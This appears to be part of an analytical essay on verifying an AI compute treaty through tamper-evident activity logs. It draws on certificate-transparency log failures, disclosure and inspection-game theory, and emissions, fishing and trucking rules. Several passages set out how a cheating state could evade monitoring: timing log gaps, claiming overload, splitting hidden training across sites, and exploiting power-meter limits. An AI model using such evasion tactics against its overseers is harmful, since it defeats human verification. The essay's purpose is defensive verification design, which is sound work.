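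Sleevi's *StartCom Log misbehaving* (2017) proposed disqualifying a log run by StartCom, a certificate authority, because it had added some certificates very late and others never, apparently over a long period and without reporting any incident. Cloudflare had submitted 2,170 certificates in just under three weeks and found two missing, or about 0.1%. Ayer checked receipts in public logs and found 85 that StartCom hadn't honoured. StartCom agreed to stop accepting certificates, but ten days after the complaint it still had no explanation. Chrome lets an endpoint fail to answer 1% of the time but is far stricter about unhonoured receipts, partly because, as Sleevi noted, a receipt without a matching record is indisputable cryptographic evidence.

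Chrome gives considerable weight to explanations. In October 2025, Acer listed "101% Communication" among its requirements, along with availability and correctness, meaning incident reports and notice of maintenance. Chrome also checks what removing a log would break before retiring it. In *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, DeBlasio (2025) announced, also in October, that the policy would say more about how the team assesses severity.

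### Closing the log to keep its promises

After the DigiCert failure, Devon O'Brien of the Chrome team advised all operators to disable submissions as soon as they notice that a log is misbehaving or about to miss a deadline. He wrote in the thread Blevins had started that temporarily refusing certificates does much less harm than other serious failures. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert replied that this was new to him but made total sense.

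DigiCert soon had to use the advice when the signing backlog at Yeti2025 began to grow on April 29, and it stopped submissions. In the discussion thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025), Rick Roos of DigiCert explained that the database needed up to 12 more servers, which might take 12 days to add. Those 288 hours would be about 13 times what the availability rule allows. Another participant noted that Chrome's policy encourages operators to prioritize timely inclusion over accepting new certificates.

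The work took about three days, still more than three times the allowance. Chrome then said it had no concerns about reopening the log, in effect overlooking a breach of the availability rule because the operator was trying to avoid breaking its promises. The repair kept the log in use for about two months. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the log's retirement in July.

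In September two newer DigiCert logs had the opposite problem, accepting certificates while most attempts to download entries returned errors. In *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*, Ayer (2025) estimated that the logs had issued tens of millions of receipts, some issued more than 24 hours earlier, for certificates that monitors couldn't read. DigiCert, whose own alerts had failed again, stopped submissions half an hour after Ayer's message and resumed them the next day.

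### What a treaty could borrow

Closing a log is a safe response for certificates because a certificate without receipts doesn't work in Chrome. But an unlogged training run produces the same model as a logged one, so if a treaty let a state close its activity log during a fault while the chips kept running, the state would gain unmonitored computing time from the fault. The equivalent of O'Brien's advice would be the rule suggested earlier, that no large job can start until the log has recorded it.

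Retirement is even harder to copy. Chrome can retire a log without losing the record of anyone's certificates, because other logs hold copies. Retirement is also a fairly mild penalty for the operator. *DigiCert 2027 logs* (Blevins, 2025) gave details of new logs in July 2025, eight days after Chrome had announced its fourth retirement of a DigiCert log that year, and DeBlasio replied that he was glad to see them. During the Aviator dispute, Sleevi had said that losing a log shouldn't hurt an operator's reputation much, since the system was built for logs to come and go.

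A treaty verifier would never have a substitute for a state's log. Chrome had a mild version of this problem in April 2025. DeBlasio thought it wise to close Yeti2025 soon, but closing it immediately would have left DigiCert without a log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year. A replacement would have taken around 100 days to test and distribute, so he hoped to keep Yeti2025 running until July.

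A violator might also want its log to be disqualified. If a treaty copied Chrome's rule that a retired log needn't keep running, a state that wanted to escape monitoring could let its log fail for a month, blame an overloaded database and wait for the verifier to disqualify the log. The state could then stop running the log without announcing that it was leaving the treaty, and could also complain of unfair treatment.

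A treaty could avoid this by disqualifying the log and keeping the duty to log. The following arrangement adapts Chrome's practice and doesn't come from any published treaty draft:

1. The verifier declares the failed log closed from a certain date. The keeper signs a final checkpoint, as Aviator's operators did, and hands over whatever proofs are needed to connect it to the last checkpoint the verifier holds.
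2. Records under checkpoints that the verifier received before the failure keep their value as evidence. The keeper can't use its own fault to cast doubt on them.
3. The keeper opens a new log with a new key, and its first record contains the root from the old log's final checkpoint. Chrome also insists on a new key when an operator replaces a disqualified log.
4. Until the new log has passed its tests, the keeper's records count only alongside independent evidence, such as power readings or hashes from a network tap. This corresponds to Chrome's rule that a retired log's receipt needs another from a log in good standing.

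A replacement that took 100 days would come too late here, since at the assumed speeds 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit in less than three days. The parties would have to test a spare log in advance and keep it ready. Switching to it still wouldn't recover any job that the keeper never recorded during the failure.

The browsers' discretion would be harder to carry over to an AI treaty. Operators accept that Chrome and Apple can drop them for any reason, because they need the browsers and have no say. A government would hardly give a rival the same power. The Aviator log was 2.2 hours late and nobody alleged bad faith, yet the argument over whether Google was judging itself fairly lasted about four weeks, and the log closed anyway. Between two hostile states, one side would see any lenient decision as weakness, and the other would see any strict one as a pretext. Fixed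 limits would reduce such arguments, but with a published allowance of 21.6 hours, a dishonest keeper would know how long it could stay silent before anyone was entitled to act.

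## What a verifier can infer from silence

A fixed time limit determines when a verifier may act on missing logs, but the verifier must still decide what to believe before then. Missing logs can't prove cheating, but they can change how likely the verifier should think it is. Economists have shown that silence is as damaging as a confession under certain conditions, one of which is that the silent party is known to be able to disclose the information. That condition fails if an outage could have stopped the party from publishing its logs.

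### When silence amounts to a confession

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can hide any of the data he holds about a product but can't misreport it. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer. Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman, who also published on the subject in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

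Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. The argument needs these premises:

1. A student can show an employer a genuine transcript or nothing. Forgery is impossible.
2. Showing the transcript costs nothing.
3. The employer knows that every student has one.
4. Every student wants the employer to think as well of them as possible.
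5. The employer judges silent students by the average grade of those who would choose silence, and the students know this.

If only students with a GPA of at least 3.8 show their transcripts, the silent ones average 2.9, so every silent student above 2.9 would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain. The employer can therefore treat anyone who stays silent as having a 2.0, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

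The argument applies quite well to a single record under a checkpoint the verifier already holds, because the keeper can neither forge the record nor deny that it exists. If the record contains nothing secret and the keeper still won't open it, the verifier has good reason to assume the worst about its contents.

Secrecy violates premise 2. If showing a transcript hurt a student as much as losing 0.1 grade points, Smith's equation for costly disclosure would put the cutoff at 2.2, and the bottom tenth would stay silent. Opening records that describe military work also harms a state, and the verifier doesn't know by how much. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the sender knows, with secrecy as a finite cost and having nothing to show as an infinite one. They find that when these costs are small, more uncertainty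 about them makes disclosure less likely. A state may therefore make its silence less suspicious by staying vague about how sensitive its work is.

### How honest outages provide cover

An outage breaks premise 3. Milgrom acknowledged that he had made an extreme assumption, since his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested letting the amount of data vary uncheckably, but left that to others. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) takes a similar step and studies company managers who might have no information and can't prove that they have none. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) derives the equation for how much bad news such managers can hide.

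To apply it to a log, give each month's log a score between 0, a blatant violation, and 1, a spotless month, with all scores equally likely. With probability p, an outage destroys the log. Otherwise the state can show it or falsely claim an outage. The state shows any log that scores at least T and hides the rest. At a score of exactly T, it must do equally well either way, so T has to equal the average score behind a silence:

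```
p × (1/2 − T)  =  (1 − p) × T²/2

which gives    T = √p / (1 + √p)
```

The left side measures how far genuine outages, whose scores average 1/2, pull the silent average above T, and the right side how far the hidden logs pull it below.

With a 4% outage rate, T is 1/6. Out of 100 months, outages account for 4 silences and the state hides the log in another 16. The average score behind the 20 silences is (4 × 1/2 + 16 × 1/12) / 20, which is 1/6, as required. Other outage rates give:

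| Outage rate | Logs the state can hide, if they survive | Silent months in 100 | Silences that are genuine outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 9% | 10 | 10% |
| 4% | Worst 17% | 20 | 20% |
| 25% | Worst 33% | 50 | 50% |

More frequent honest outages give more cover for withholding logs, and this holds beyond this example. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) note in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that the disclosure cutoff always moves with the chance that the manager has information. Withholding falls more slowly than outages do. Cutting outages from 4% to 1% removes three quarters of them but less than half of the withholding.

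The table is not a forecast, because it assumes evenly spread scores and most real sites would presumably comply in most months. Dye's model also assumes that the verifier knows the outage rate and that the state cannot influence it. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski drop the last assumption and let managers choose how likely they are to be informed. A monitored party makes a similar choice when it buys logging equipment, and it might prefer unreliable equipment. This is another reason to specify the battery and the satellite link in the treaty.

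A keeper can also hide part of a log. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a fund manager who conceals poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. If power fails at a data center at 18:00, the keeper could likewise claim the log crashed at noon and discard six hours of records. It can't do this for periods already covered by a delivered checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints would limit what it could discard to less than an hour of records.

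Concealment sometimes comes to light later. Jung and Kwon point out that after investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release information showing that things aren't quite so bad. The manager must have been withholding it. A verifier should be similarly wary if a "lost" record turns up the day after a rival publishes power readings that suggest something worse than the record shows, although the timing is sometimes a coincidence.

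### One gap, then another

A verifier that finds a gap needs to know how much to raise its estimate that the state is cheating. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule if it can supply three numbers. Suppose, for example, that 2% of sites are cheating in a given month, and that the chance of a long gap that month is 5% at an honest site and 60% at a cheating site.

Out of 1,000 sites, 20 are cheating, and 12 of those have a long gap. Of the 980 honest sites, 49 have one. So 12 of the 61 sites with gaps are cheating, or about 20%. The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds:

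```
Odds of cheating before the gap:    2 : 98     =  1 : 49
Weight of the gap as evidence:      60% / 5%   =  12
Odds of cheating after the gap:     12 : 49, or about 20%
```

A long gap raises the estimated probability of cheating about tenfold, but the site is still probably honest. A month without one is mildly reassuring and lowers the estimate from 2% to about 0.9%.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A hostile government that started with an estimate of 10% would now be at 57%, while a friendly one that started at 0.1% would be at just over 1%. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to do anything even if they agreed on every fact about the gap.

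Now the site has another long gap the following month. It is tempting to multiply by 12 again, which gives odds of 144 to 49, or 75%. But this assumes that an honest site's chance of a long gap is still 5%, when whatever caused the earlier one may still be there. If a worn-out generator is to blame and nobody has replaced it, the chance might be 50%. The new gap then has a weight of only 60/50, or 1.2, and the estimate rises from 20% to 23%. (A cheater might also be more likely to repeat itself, if its run needs several months. Raising its chance from 60% to 90% brings the estimate to 31%.)

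The verifier can make the next gap far more informative by inspecting the repair. If its engineers watch the operator replace the generator and test the new one, the old fault no longer explains another gap. The chance of a gap from an honest operator might then fall back to 5%, and 75% would be about right.

### Logging fails when the site is busy

Dye's model also assumes that outages are unrelated to what the lost evidence would have shown. Real logs tend to fail under heavy use, as DigiCert's did in 2025, and a large prohibited training run would also keep a site busy.

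Certificate authorities keep internal audit logs of how they issued each certificate, separate from the public Certificate Transparency logs. *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (2026), a preliminary report by one such authority, Certainly, describes a gap in these internal logs. On April 1 and 2, 2026, Certainly tested how fast its systems could issue certificates and sustained 280 to 360 a second. The channel carrying log messages to the operating system's logging service couldn't keep up, so 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected audit entries. The test software had requested 5,867 of these, and the other was an ordinary customer certificate.

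The certificate authority Certainly found the loss during its annual audit, and all the certificates had expired by the time it reported the problem. It could at least count the missing records, because the certificates existed independently of the audit log. A verifier would need something similar, such as the numbered tap batches suggested earlier, to know how many records a busy site had lost.

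In May 2026 the software company GitLab had a comparable failure. Its *Redis primary CPU saturation on redis-sidekiq nodes approaching capacity limit* (2026) describes about three hours in which audit records disappeared for every customer who had them streamed, while a central data store was running out of processing capacity.

The meaning of a long gap in a site's log depends on how much work the site has declared. Suppose an honest site has a 20% chance of a long gap if it has declared a full schedule, and a 1% chance if it has declared itself nearly idle, while a cheater has a 60% chance in either case. If the prior probability of cheating is 2%, a long gap raises it to 6% at the busy site and 55% at the idle one. A cheater would therefore declare a heavy program of lawful work before withholding logs. Power readings wouldn't reveal the cheating, because they would be high either way.

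Overload is a less plausible excuse when a log keeps only one record per job. Certainly's logging failed because of the number of certificates per second, whereas a prohibited run could fill 10,000 chips for three days and require a single record. A verifier told that the log was overloaded should ask how many records were arriving and compare the answer with the tap's count. A cheater could flood the log with thousands of tiny jobs, but would then have to explain them. The treaty could also require a test of the log at, say, twice the busiest expected rate, provided somebody counts the records afterwards.

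Some long failures have nothing to do with load. OpenAI (2026) reported losing entries from the audit log that business customers use to track changes to their accounts, such as new access keys. In November 2025, engineers split a large service into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish its entries. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from a customer on February 19, 2026, and fixed it in just over two hours. The company could rebuild some of the entries, but could not recover who had made each change, which an investigator would probably want most.

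An AI developer can lose records for about three months without noticing and without any apparent motive. The log in that case covered customer accounts, not training runs, and a treaty log would presumably get more attention. Still, a verifier shouldn't assume that any competent company would have noticed a long gap and conclude that the gap must be deliberate.

A changed explanation is not good evidence of lying either. Google Trust Services (2025), Google's certificate authority, found that its audit log lacked one entry for one certificate. Its staff first blamed a load test and restarted jobs in several locations. They later traced the loss to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes finish in the wrong order.

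### An opponent who knows the alarm rule

The 60% in the Bayes example can't be constant, because a cheater that knows what the verifier finds suspicious will avoid it. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and treats inspection as a statistical test with an opponent who plans ahead.

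Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can accuse an honest party, with probability α, or miss a violation, with probability β. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, summarise how Avenhaus and colleagues solve the game:

1. The inspector fixes a false-alarm rate α and considers only tests with that rate.
2. For each test, the inspector assumes that the violator will choose whichever violation the test is most likely to miss.
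3. The inspector picks the test with the lowest β in that worst case.
4. Repeating this for other values of α shows how many missed violations each level of false alarms would prevent, and the inspector chooses among them.

A simple time limit does badly in step 2. If the verifier investigates only silences longer than 24 hours, a site with 100,000 chips can stop publishing for eight hours, pass the upper limit in the MIRI draft after about seven, and then resume. The rule would catch a careless violator, but its worst-case β is 100%. A verifier that investigated a random 30% of all gaps, however short, would have a worst-case β of 70%, assuming investigations always find the violation.

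Is 70% low enough to deter anyone? In Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state gains d from undetected cheating, loses b if the inspector catches it, and loses f from a false alarm. It does better by complying if:

```
β < (b − f × α) / (b + d)
```

If b = 3, d = 1 and false alarms do no harm, β only has to be below 75%, so the random rule deters cheating. But suppose that each investigation does 2 units of harm to an innocent state, and that the state will have one gap whether or not it cheats. With α at 30%, β must then be below 60%, and the rule no longer deters, because a state that expects to be harmed even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Investigating more gaps lowers β but also raises α, so the verifier would have to investigate more than half of them to deter cheating. If an investigation did only 0.5 units of harm to an innocent state, investigating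 30% would be enough. Keeping investigations discreet and limiting the harm they do therefore helps with deterrence as well as diplomacy.

Avenhaus also compares secret and announced rules. An inspector that decides privately whether to check can't expect full compliance when false alarms are possible. If every state complied, checks would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop checking, and states would then gain by cheating. An inspector can avoid this cycle if it publicly commits to a suitable rule and always follows it. The state then has no reason to cheat and complies in equilibrium.

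A verifier can publish the probability of an investigation without revealing which gaps it will investigate, by drawing lots after each gap. This addresses the worry that a published allowance tells a cheater how long it can stay silent. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a related result for an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. A verifier with an annual quota should therefore avoid using it up before the year ends.

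### Which details of a gap carry information

The timing of gaps can be evidence of withholding when the monitored party knew in advance which days' records were likely to look bad. Many American air-pollution monitors are run by the local governments whose air they measure. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors shut down more often on days when the local government's own forecast had prompted a pollution alert. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the study found clusters that also sampled less on alert days in 14 metropolitan areas.

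A gap in an activity log might be suspicious if it falls in the days just after the verifier has asked to see a particular record. If such days make up 10% of the year and a site has four unrelated gaps, the chance that at least three fall on those days is about 1 in 270. That looks like strong evidence against a site the verifier already suspected. But if the verifier searches 100 honest sites, there is a 31% chance that at least one will show the pattern by luck, so the verifier has to allow for the number of sites it has searched.

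Prior notice is harder to interpret. A party that announces maintenance two weeks ahead isn't improvising an excuse, but it has had two weeks to plan for the gap. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study American air monitors that run on a known schedule, once every six days. The air was significantly worse on the days in between because cities suppressed pollution on monitored days. It therefore matters who chooses the date. A treaty could let the operator request maintenance within a given month and let the verifier pick the day.

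Faults elsewhere provide some of the best evidence, because the monitored party usually can't fake them. Suppose half of honest long gaps coincide with a wider failure that outsiders can confirm, such as a regional blackout, but only 2% of a cheater's long gaps do. After one long gap, the 20% estimate falls to about 1% if a wider failure is confirmed and rises to 32% if there was none. A cut cable explains the gap, but the chips can keep running. A blackout explains the gap and also rules out work during it, unless the site has generators big enough to run the chips.

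The length of a gap limits what it could have hidden. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could not complete a run above the MIRI draft's upper limit in six hours, but they could push an approved run that was already close to the limit over it. A six-hour gap would worry a verifier much less at a site with 1,000 chips and no approved run.

The lengths of gaps can also form a pattern. How long a genuine repair takes depends on the fault, so some repairs should overrun any limit the treaty sets. If the limit is six hours, and a site has had eight gaps of between five and six hours and none longer, its operator is probably timing them to stay within the limit.

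## Allowances for missing records

Every log fails sometimes, so a treaty has to allow some missing records. A gap allowance can cap the total missing time, the longest single gap, the number of gaps, or the computing capacity left unlogged. If the treaty sets only one of these caps, a dishonest party can comply and still hide a great deal.

### Why a percentage isn't enough

A treaty that borrowed Chrome's 99% availability rule would allow records to be missing for 1% of every 90 days, or 21.6 hours. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP an hour. A site of that size that used its whole allowance at once could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP unrecorded, almost a third of the upper limit in the MIRI draft. A site with 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit, with a log that was still 99% complete.

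Splitting the 21.6 hours into 22 gaps of about an hour would allow nearly as much computation as one long gap, because a developer can save a half-trained model when logging resumes and continue training it in the next gap. The developer can also move the saved model between sites, so four sites with 10,000 chips each could perform 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on it by using up their allowances one after another. If the allowance resets every quarter, a site can go without records for the last 21.6 hours of March and the first 21.6 hours of April.

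Each of the other caps has its own loophole, as these illustrative values for a site with 10,000 chips show:

| The only cap in force | What the party could still do |
|---|---|
| 21.6 hours of missing time in 90 days | Take it all at once and perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| No gap longer than 6 hours | Have a 6-hour gap every day and perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No more than 3 gaps | Make each gap last a month and perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
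| 10^23 FLOP of unlogged capacity | Take it all in one gap of about 7 hours |

The cap on unlogged capacity does the most to protect the limit on training, since it uses the same unit. It should cover all of a party's sites together, or the party could move a model from site to site as described above. But it works poorly for small sites. A site with 100 chips would need 29 days to use up 10^23 FLOP, and the operator could move the chips elsewhere in that time. The cap also depends on knowing how many chips a site has. Two governments that disagree about the number of chips can still agree on how many hours of records are missing, which is a good reason to keep a cap on time as well.

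A cap on the longest gap limits how long the verifier goes without information, which preserves its time to respond. A cap on the number of gaps helps identify sites with a persistent fault, or with an operator whose faults repeatedly occur when missing records would benefit it.

No practical allowance would protect the draft's lower threshold, above which a run needs approval. A run on 10,000 chips could reach it during a 42-minute gap in the log. Keeping the missing time below 42 minutes would require a log that works 99.97% of the time.

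American air-quality rules set a generous percentage allowance, typically letting each monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter. Mu and colleagues found signs that some local governments had switched off monitors on polluted days. They point out that federal regulators ignore the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was no worse than on the days with readings. In September 2013 the monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. During that time officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, which caused traffic jams nearby. Federal investigators blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap was only about 14% of the quarter, so on its own it fell within the allowance whether or not the malfunction was genuine.

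### What a missing hour costs a power plant

The same federal regulator treats power plants differently. Most American plants that burn fossil fuels have to measure their emissions continuously and report a figure for every hour they operate. If an instrument fails, the plant has to fill in a substitute value for each missing hour, and these values get harsher as gaps become longer or more frequent.

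The formulas are in the eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Suppose a plant's instrument read 200 parts per million of sulfur dioxide in the hour before a gap and 220 in the hour after. Over the previous 720 hours with valid readings, the level exceeded 300 in 10% of hours and 340 in 5%, and it peaked at 400. The highest level the plant could ever produce is 1,000. For each missing hour, the plant would have to report:

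| Share of hours with valid readings | After a short gap | After a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 210 (up to 24 hours) | 300 (over 24 hours) |
| 90% to 95% | 210 (up to 8 hours) | 340 (over 8 hours) |
| 80% to 90% | 400 | 400 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A plant with a reliable instrument loses almost nothing from a short fault, while one with a poor record has to report the worst case even if its furnace was barely running. These values matter because regulators use the reported emissions to check compliance with trading programs, in which a plant needs an allowance for each ton it emits.

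The method of calculating the percentage is also worth copying. Under the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, a plant that has been running long enough calculates it over its last 8,760 operating hours, equal to a year of continuous operation. This period moves forward every hour, so there is no date on which the plant gets a fresh allowance. Hours when the plant is shut down don't count, so it can't improve a bad record by sitting idle, but it can service its instruments during a shutdown without lowering its percentage.

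The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) examined 3,963 generating units and found that 0.6% of the hourly data from 2015 to 2019 was missing or invalid. The study had no comparison group of plants that could leave hours blank, so it doesn't prove that the substitute values kept this rate low. The substitute values evidently do penalize honest plants, though, because about 42% of the missing hours fell into the category in which the substitute value is most likely to exceed the real emissions.

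### Manual reports and repair before the next trip

Governments track fishing vessels by satellite to keep them out of closed waters. A captain with a broken tracker could fish there unnoticed, so the rules require reports by other means and restrict what the vessel can do next. They don't call for an estimate of what happened during the gap.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires the captain to report the vessel's position at least every four hours by any available means when a vessel's tracker fails. Authorities store these manual reports in a way that distinguishes them from automatic ones. A captain who doesn't send them must do so immediately or return to port. Once in port, the vessel normally can't leave until the authorities confirm that the tracker works. If the authorities have received nothing for 12 hours, they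 contact the vessel. If that happens more than three times in a calendar year, they must have the tracker checked and investigate possible tampering.

American rules for the Pacific islands are similar. NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands* requires a report every four or six hours, depending on the vessel type. Captains must start reporting as soon as they discover the failure, without waiting for an official to notice it.

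Truck drivers in the United States get much more time. Their trucks carry electronic logging devices (ELDs), which record driving hours so that drivers don't exceed the legal maximum. FMCSA's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), guidance from the federal trucking regulator, tells a driver to report a malfunction to the employer within 24 hours and gives the employer eight days to repair or replace the device. If the device can't record hours accurately, the driver keeps a log on paper. An employer that needs longer must request an extension within five days and explain what it has done so far. The regulation, which J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026) reproduces, also requires the driver to reconstruct the records for the current day and the previous seven days if they are no longer available.

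The trucking rules ignore a very short fault on its own but count the total time lost to such faults. A device that has been without power for a total of 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours counts as malfunctioning, even if no single interruption lasted more than a minute or two.

Eight days would be far too long for a data center, because at the assumed speeds 10,000 chips could perform 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, nearly three times the MIRI draft's upper limit. A driver's paper log is weak evidence because the driver could write anything in it, and so is a job list that an operator types up while its log is down. But the list does commit the operator to an account of the gap before the operator knows what other evidence will emerge. The European practice of keeping manual reports separate would prevent anyone from later mistaking that account for a proper record.

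Fishing rules offer a better way to handle jobs already running when the log fails. A vessel whose tracker fails at sea can finish its trip if it sends manual reports, but it can't begin another until the tracker is repaired. Similarly, a data center could finish its current jobs if it sent signed job lists every few hours by another route, but it couldn't start any large new jobs. Some jobs last for months, so a treaty would still have to limit how long they could continue this way.

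### Charging a gap as full use

A treaty could combine these restrictions with a penalty for missing hours, like the one in the power-plant rule. The following scheme adapts that rule and doesn't come from any published treaty draft. For every unlogged hour, the verifier assumes that each affected chip was training at full speed and subtracts that much computation from the amount the party may use.

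The more lenient rows of the power-plant table, which average the hours before and after a gap, wouldn't work for AI activity logs. Those hours are a reasonable guide to a furnace's emissions during the gap, but an AI operator can easily run light work for an hour, stop the log, start a hidden training run, and return to light work before the log resumes. Averaging would then count the gap as light work. Missing time therefore has to be counted as full use from the first minute.

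"Full speed" here means 40% of the chips' rated speed, as in the earlier calculations. Drafters might prefer to use the rated speed itself. Every figure would then be two and a half times as large, but the parties would not have to argue about how efficient a hidden run could be.

The scheme also needs a limit from which to deduct the missing hours. The MIRI draft limits each training run but not a site's total, so a treaty using this scheme would have to add a quarterly limit on training. A limit on all computation wouldn't work, because a busy site would have used those hours anyway and would lose almost nothing from the deduction.

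The verifier should also assume that all the unlogged computation went into whichever approved run is closest to the limit. If a run has officially used 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the party has 10^23 unlogged FLOP, the run counts as 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP and is over the limit. A developer would have to leave some room below the limit in case its log failed.

Missing hours shouldn't all carry the same penalty in the end. Planned maintenance should carry none if the operator can show that the chips were off, because they couldn't have been training. Fishing rules contain a simple version of this test. Under the UK government's *Device requirements* and an older EU regulation, *General conditions for access to waters and resources*, a vessel can switch off its tracker in port if it has given notice and its next report shows that it hasn't moved. In principle, the vessel could leave and return to the same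 berth while its tracker is off. Electricity meters would make the test harder to cheat because their readings only go up. If the verifier's own meters cover every supply to the chips, including the generators, unchanged readings mean that nothing ran.

If the operator services the log while the chips keep working, the treaty should count that as an ordinary gap, however much notice the operator gave. Mu and colleagues described suspicious shutdowns of pollution monitors to federal officials, who suggested that local agencies might have been servicing the monitors to prepare for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance, if it happened, made the monitors miss the pollution peaks.

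The verifier should charge late records in full, then cancel the charge if they match evidence it already holds, such as hashes from a network tap. Without that evidence the charge should stand, because the operator could have made up the records during the delay. Even if the charge is cancelled, a late record should still count towards the caps on missing time, the longest gap and the number of gaps, because the delay left the verifier less time to respond.

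The charge for a lost record is permanent, but it needn't cover the whole site. If the tap numbers show that a single batch is missing, the verifier can limit the charge to the chips behind that tap and the time between the neighbouring batches.

### One quarter at one site

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has a training budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the quarter and plans to use 1.7 × 10^24 of it. Its log then has four interruptions. The charges are in units of 10^22 FLOP, so the budget is 200 and the planned training is 170.

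| Interruption | Hours | Chips affected | Full charge | Final charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance, with meters showing the chips off | 10 | 10,000 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Logging software crashes and loses its records | 3 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Network fault; records arrive late and match the tap's hashes | 8 | 10,000 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Disk failure destroys the records of half the site | 5 | 5,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
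| Total | | | 33.8 | 7.9 |

The final charge of 7.9 is about 4% of the budget, and the site can complete its planned training with 22 units to spare. Without the meters and the tap, the full charge of 33.8 would apply, and the site would have to give up 3.8 units of planned training. In this example, the meters and the tap reduce the charge by almost 26 units. An operator that would otherwise object to a rival's equipment on its premises might see that as a reason to accept it.

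The site has 16 hours of missing time, three gaps and 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP of unlogged capacity, all within the illustrative caps above. The maintenance doesn't count because the chips were off. But the network fault lasted eight hours, two more than the longest permitted gap, so the site has broken that cap even though the fault carries no penalty.

### Honest faults and bought secrecy

The scheme can penalize an operator for bad luck. The operator whose software crashed for three hours lost 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training, though it may have done nothing wrong. But the verifier can't find out what the chips did in those three hours, so one side has to bear the uncertainty. The operator is the better choice because it can buy a second disk or a spare log, whereas the verifier can only wait. The verifier can also apply the charge without accusing anyone of cheating, so the two governments don't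 have to agree first on whether the crash was genuine.

This reply is less convincing when the operator couldn't have prevented the fault. A regional blackout usually stops the chips as well as the log, so meters that keep their readings would cancel the charge. But if an earthquake destroys the logging equipment and not the chips, the site is still charged for an accident. A crash on the last day of the quarter could also push a site over its budget when it can no longer cut back. The treaty could deduct that charge from the next quarter's budget.

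A more serious objection is that a party could use spare training budget to hide a prohibited run. Suppose the same site plans to use only half of its training budget. The other 10^24 FLOP would cover 69 hours of missing records, just long enough for 10,000 chips to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit. A state could then stop its log for almost three days and complete a prohibited run, giving up only computation it didn't need. Deducting more computation for each missing hour wouldn't solve this, because a state with a large enough budget could still cover the gap.

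Exceeding a cap therefore has to be a breach however much budget a party has left, and the charge would apply only to gaps below the caps. With a cap of 10^23 FLOP, a party could use its budget to cover at most a tenth of the computation in a prohibited run each quarter.

Even this allowance adds up, because a party can save a model and resume training it the next quarter. A party that used its full allowance every time could assemble 10^24 FLOP of hidden training in two and a half years. The treaty should therefore require a running total of unlogged computation over several years, with a limit. An honest party with an unreliable log would slowly approach that limit too, so reaching it should probably trigger an inspection, not an automatic finding of cheating.

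### When a second source can reduce the charge

Power plants can also rely on other evidence. If a certified backup instrument works while the main one is down, the hour counts as measured. A plant that removes sulfur from its exhaust can use a lower substitute value in the harsher rows of the table if it shows that the removal equipment was working during the gap. A treaty could make the same distinction. A spare log that kept running would mean there was no gap, while a separate sensor might narrow down what the chips could have been doing. The sensor would need its own battery and memory, or the fault that stopped the log might stop the sensor too.

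Measuring a busy site's electricity use reveals little about its computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can run its declared work as efficiently as possible, let the verifier believe it used more energy, and run hidden work with the difference.

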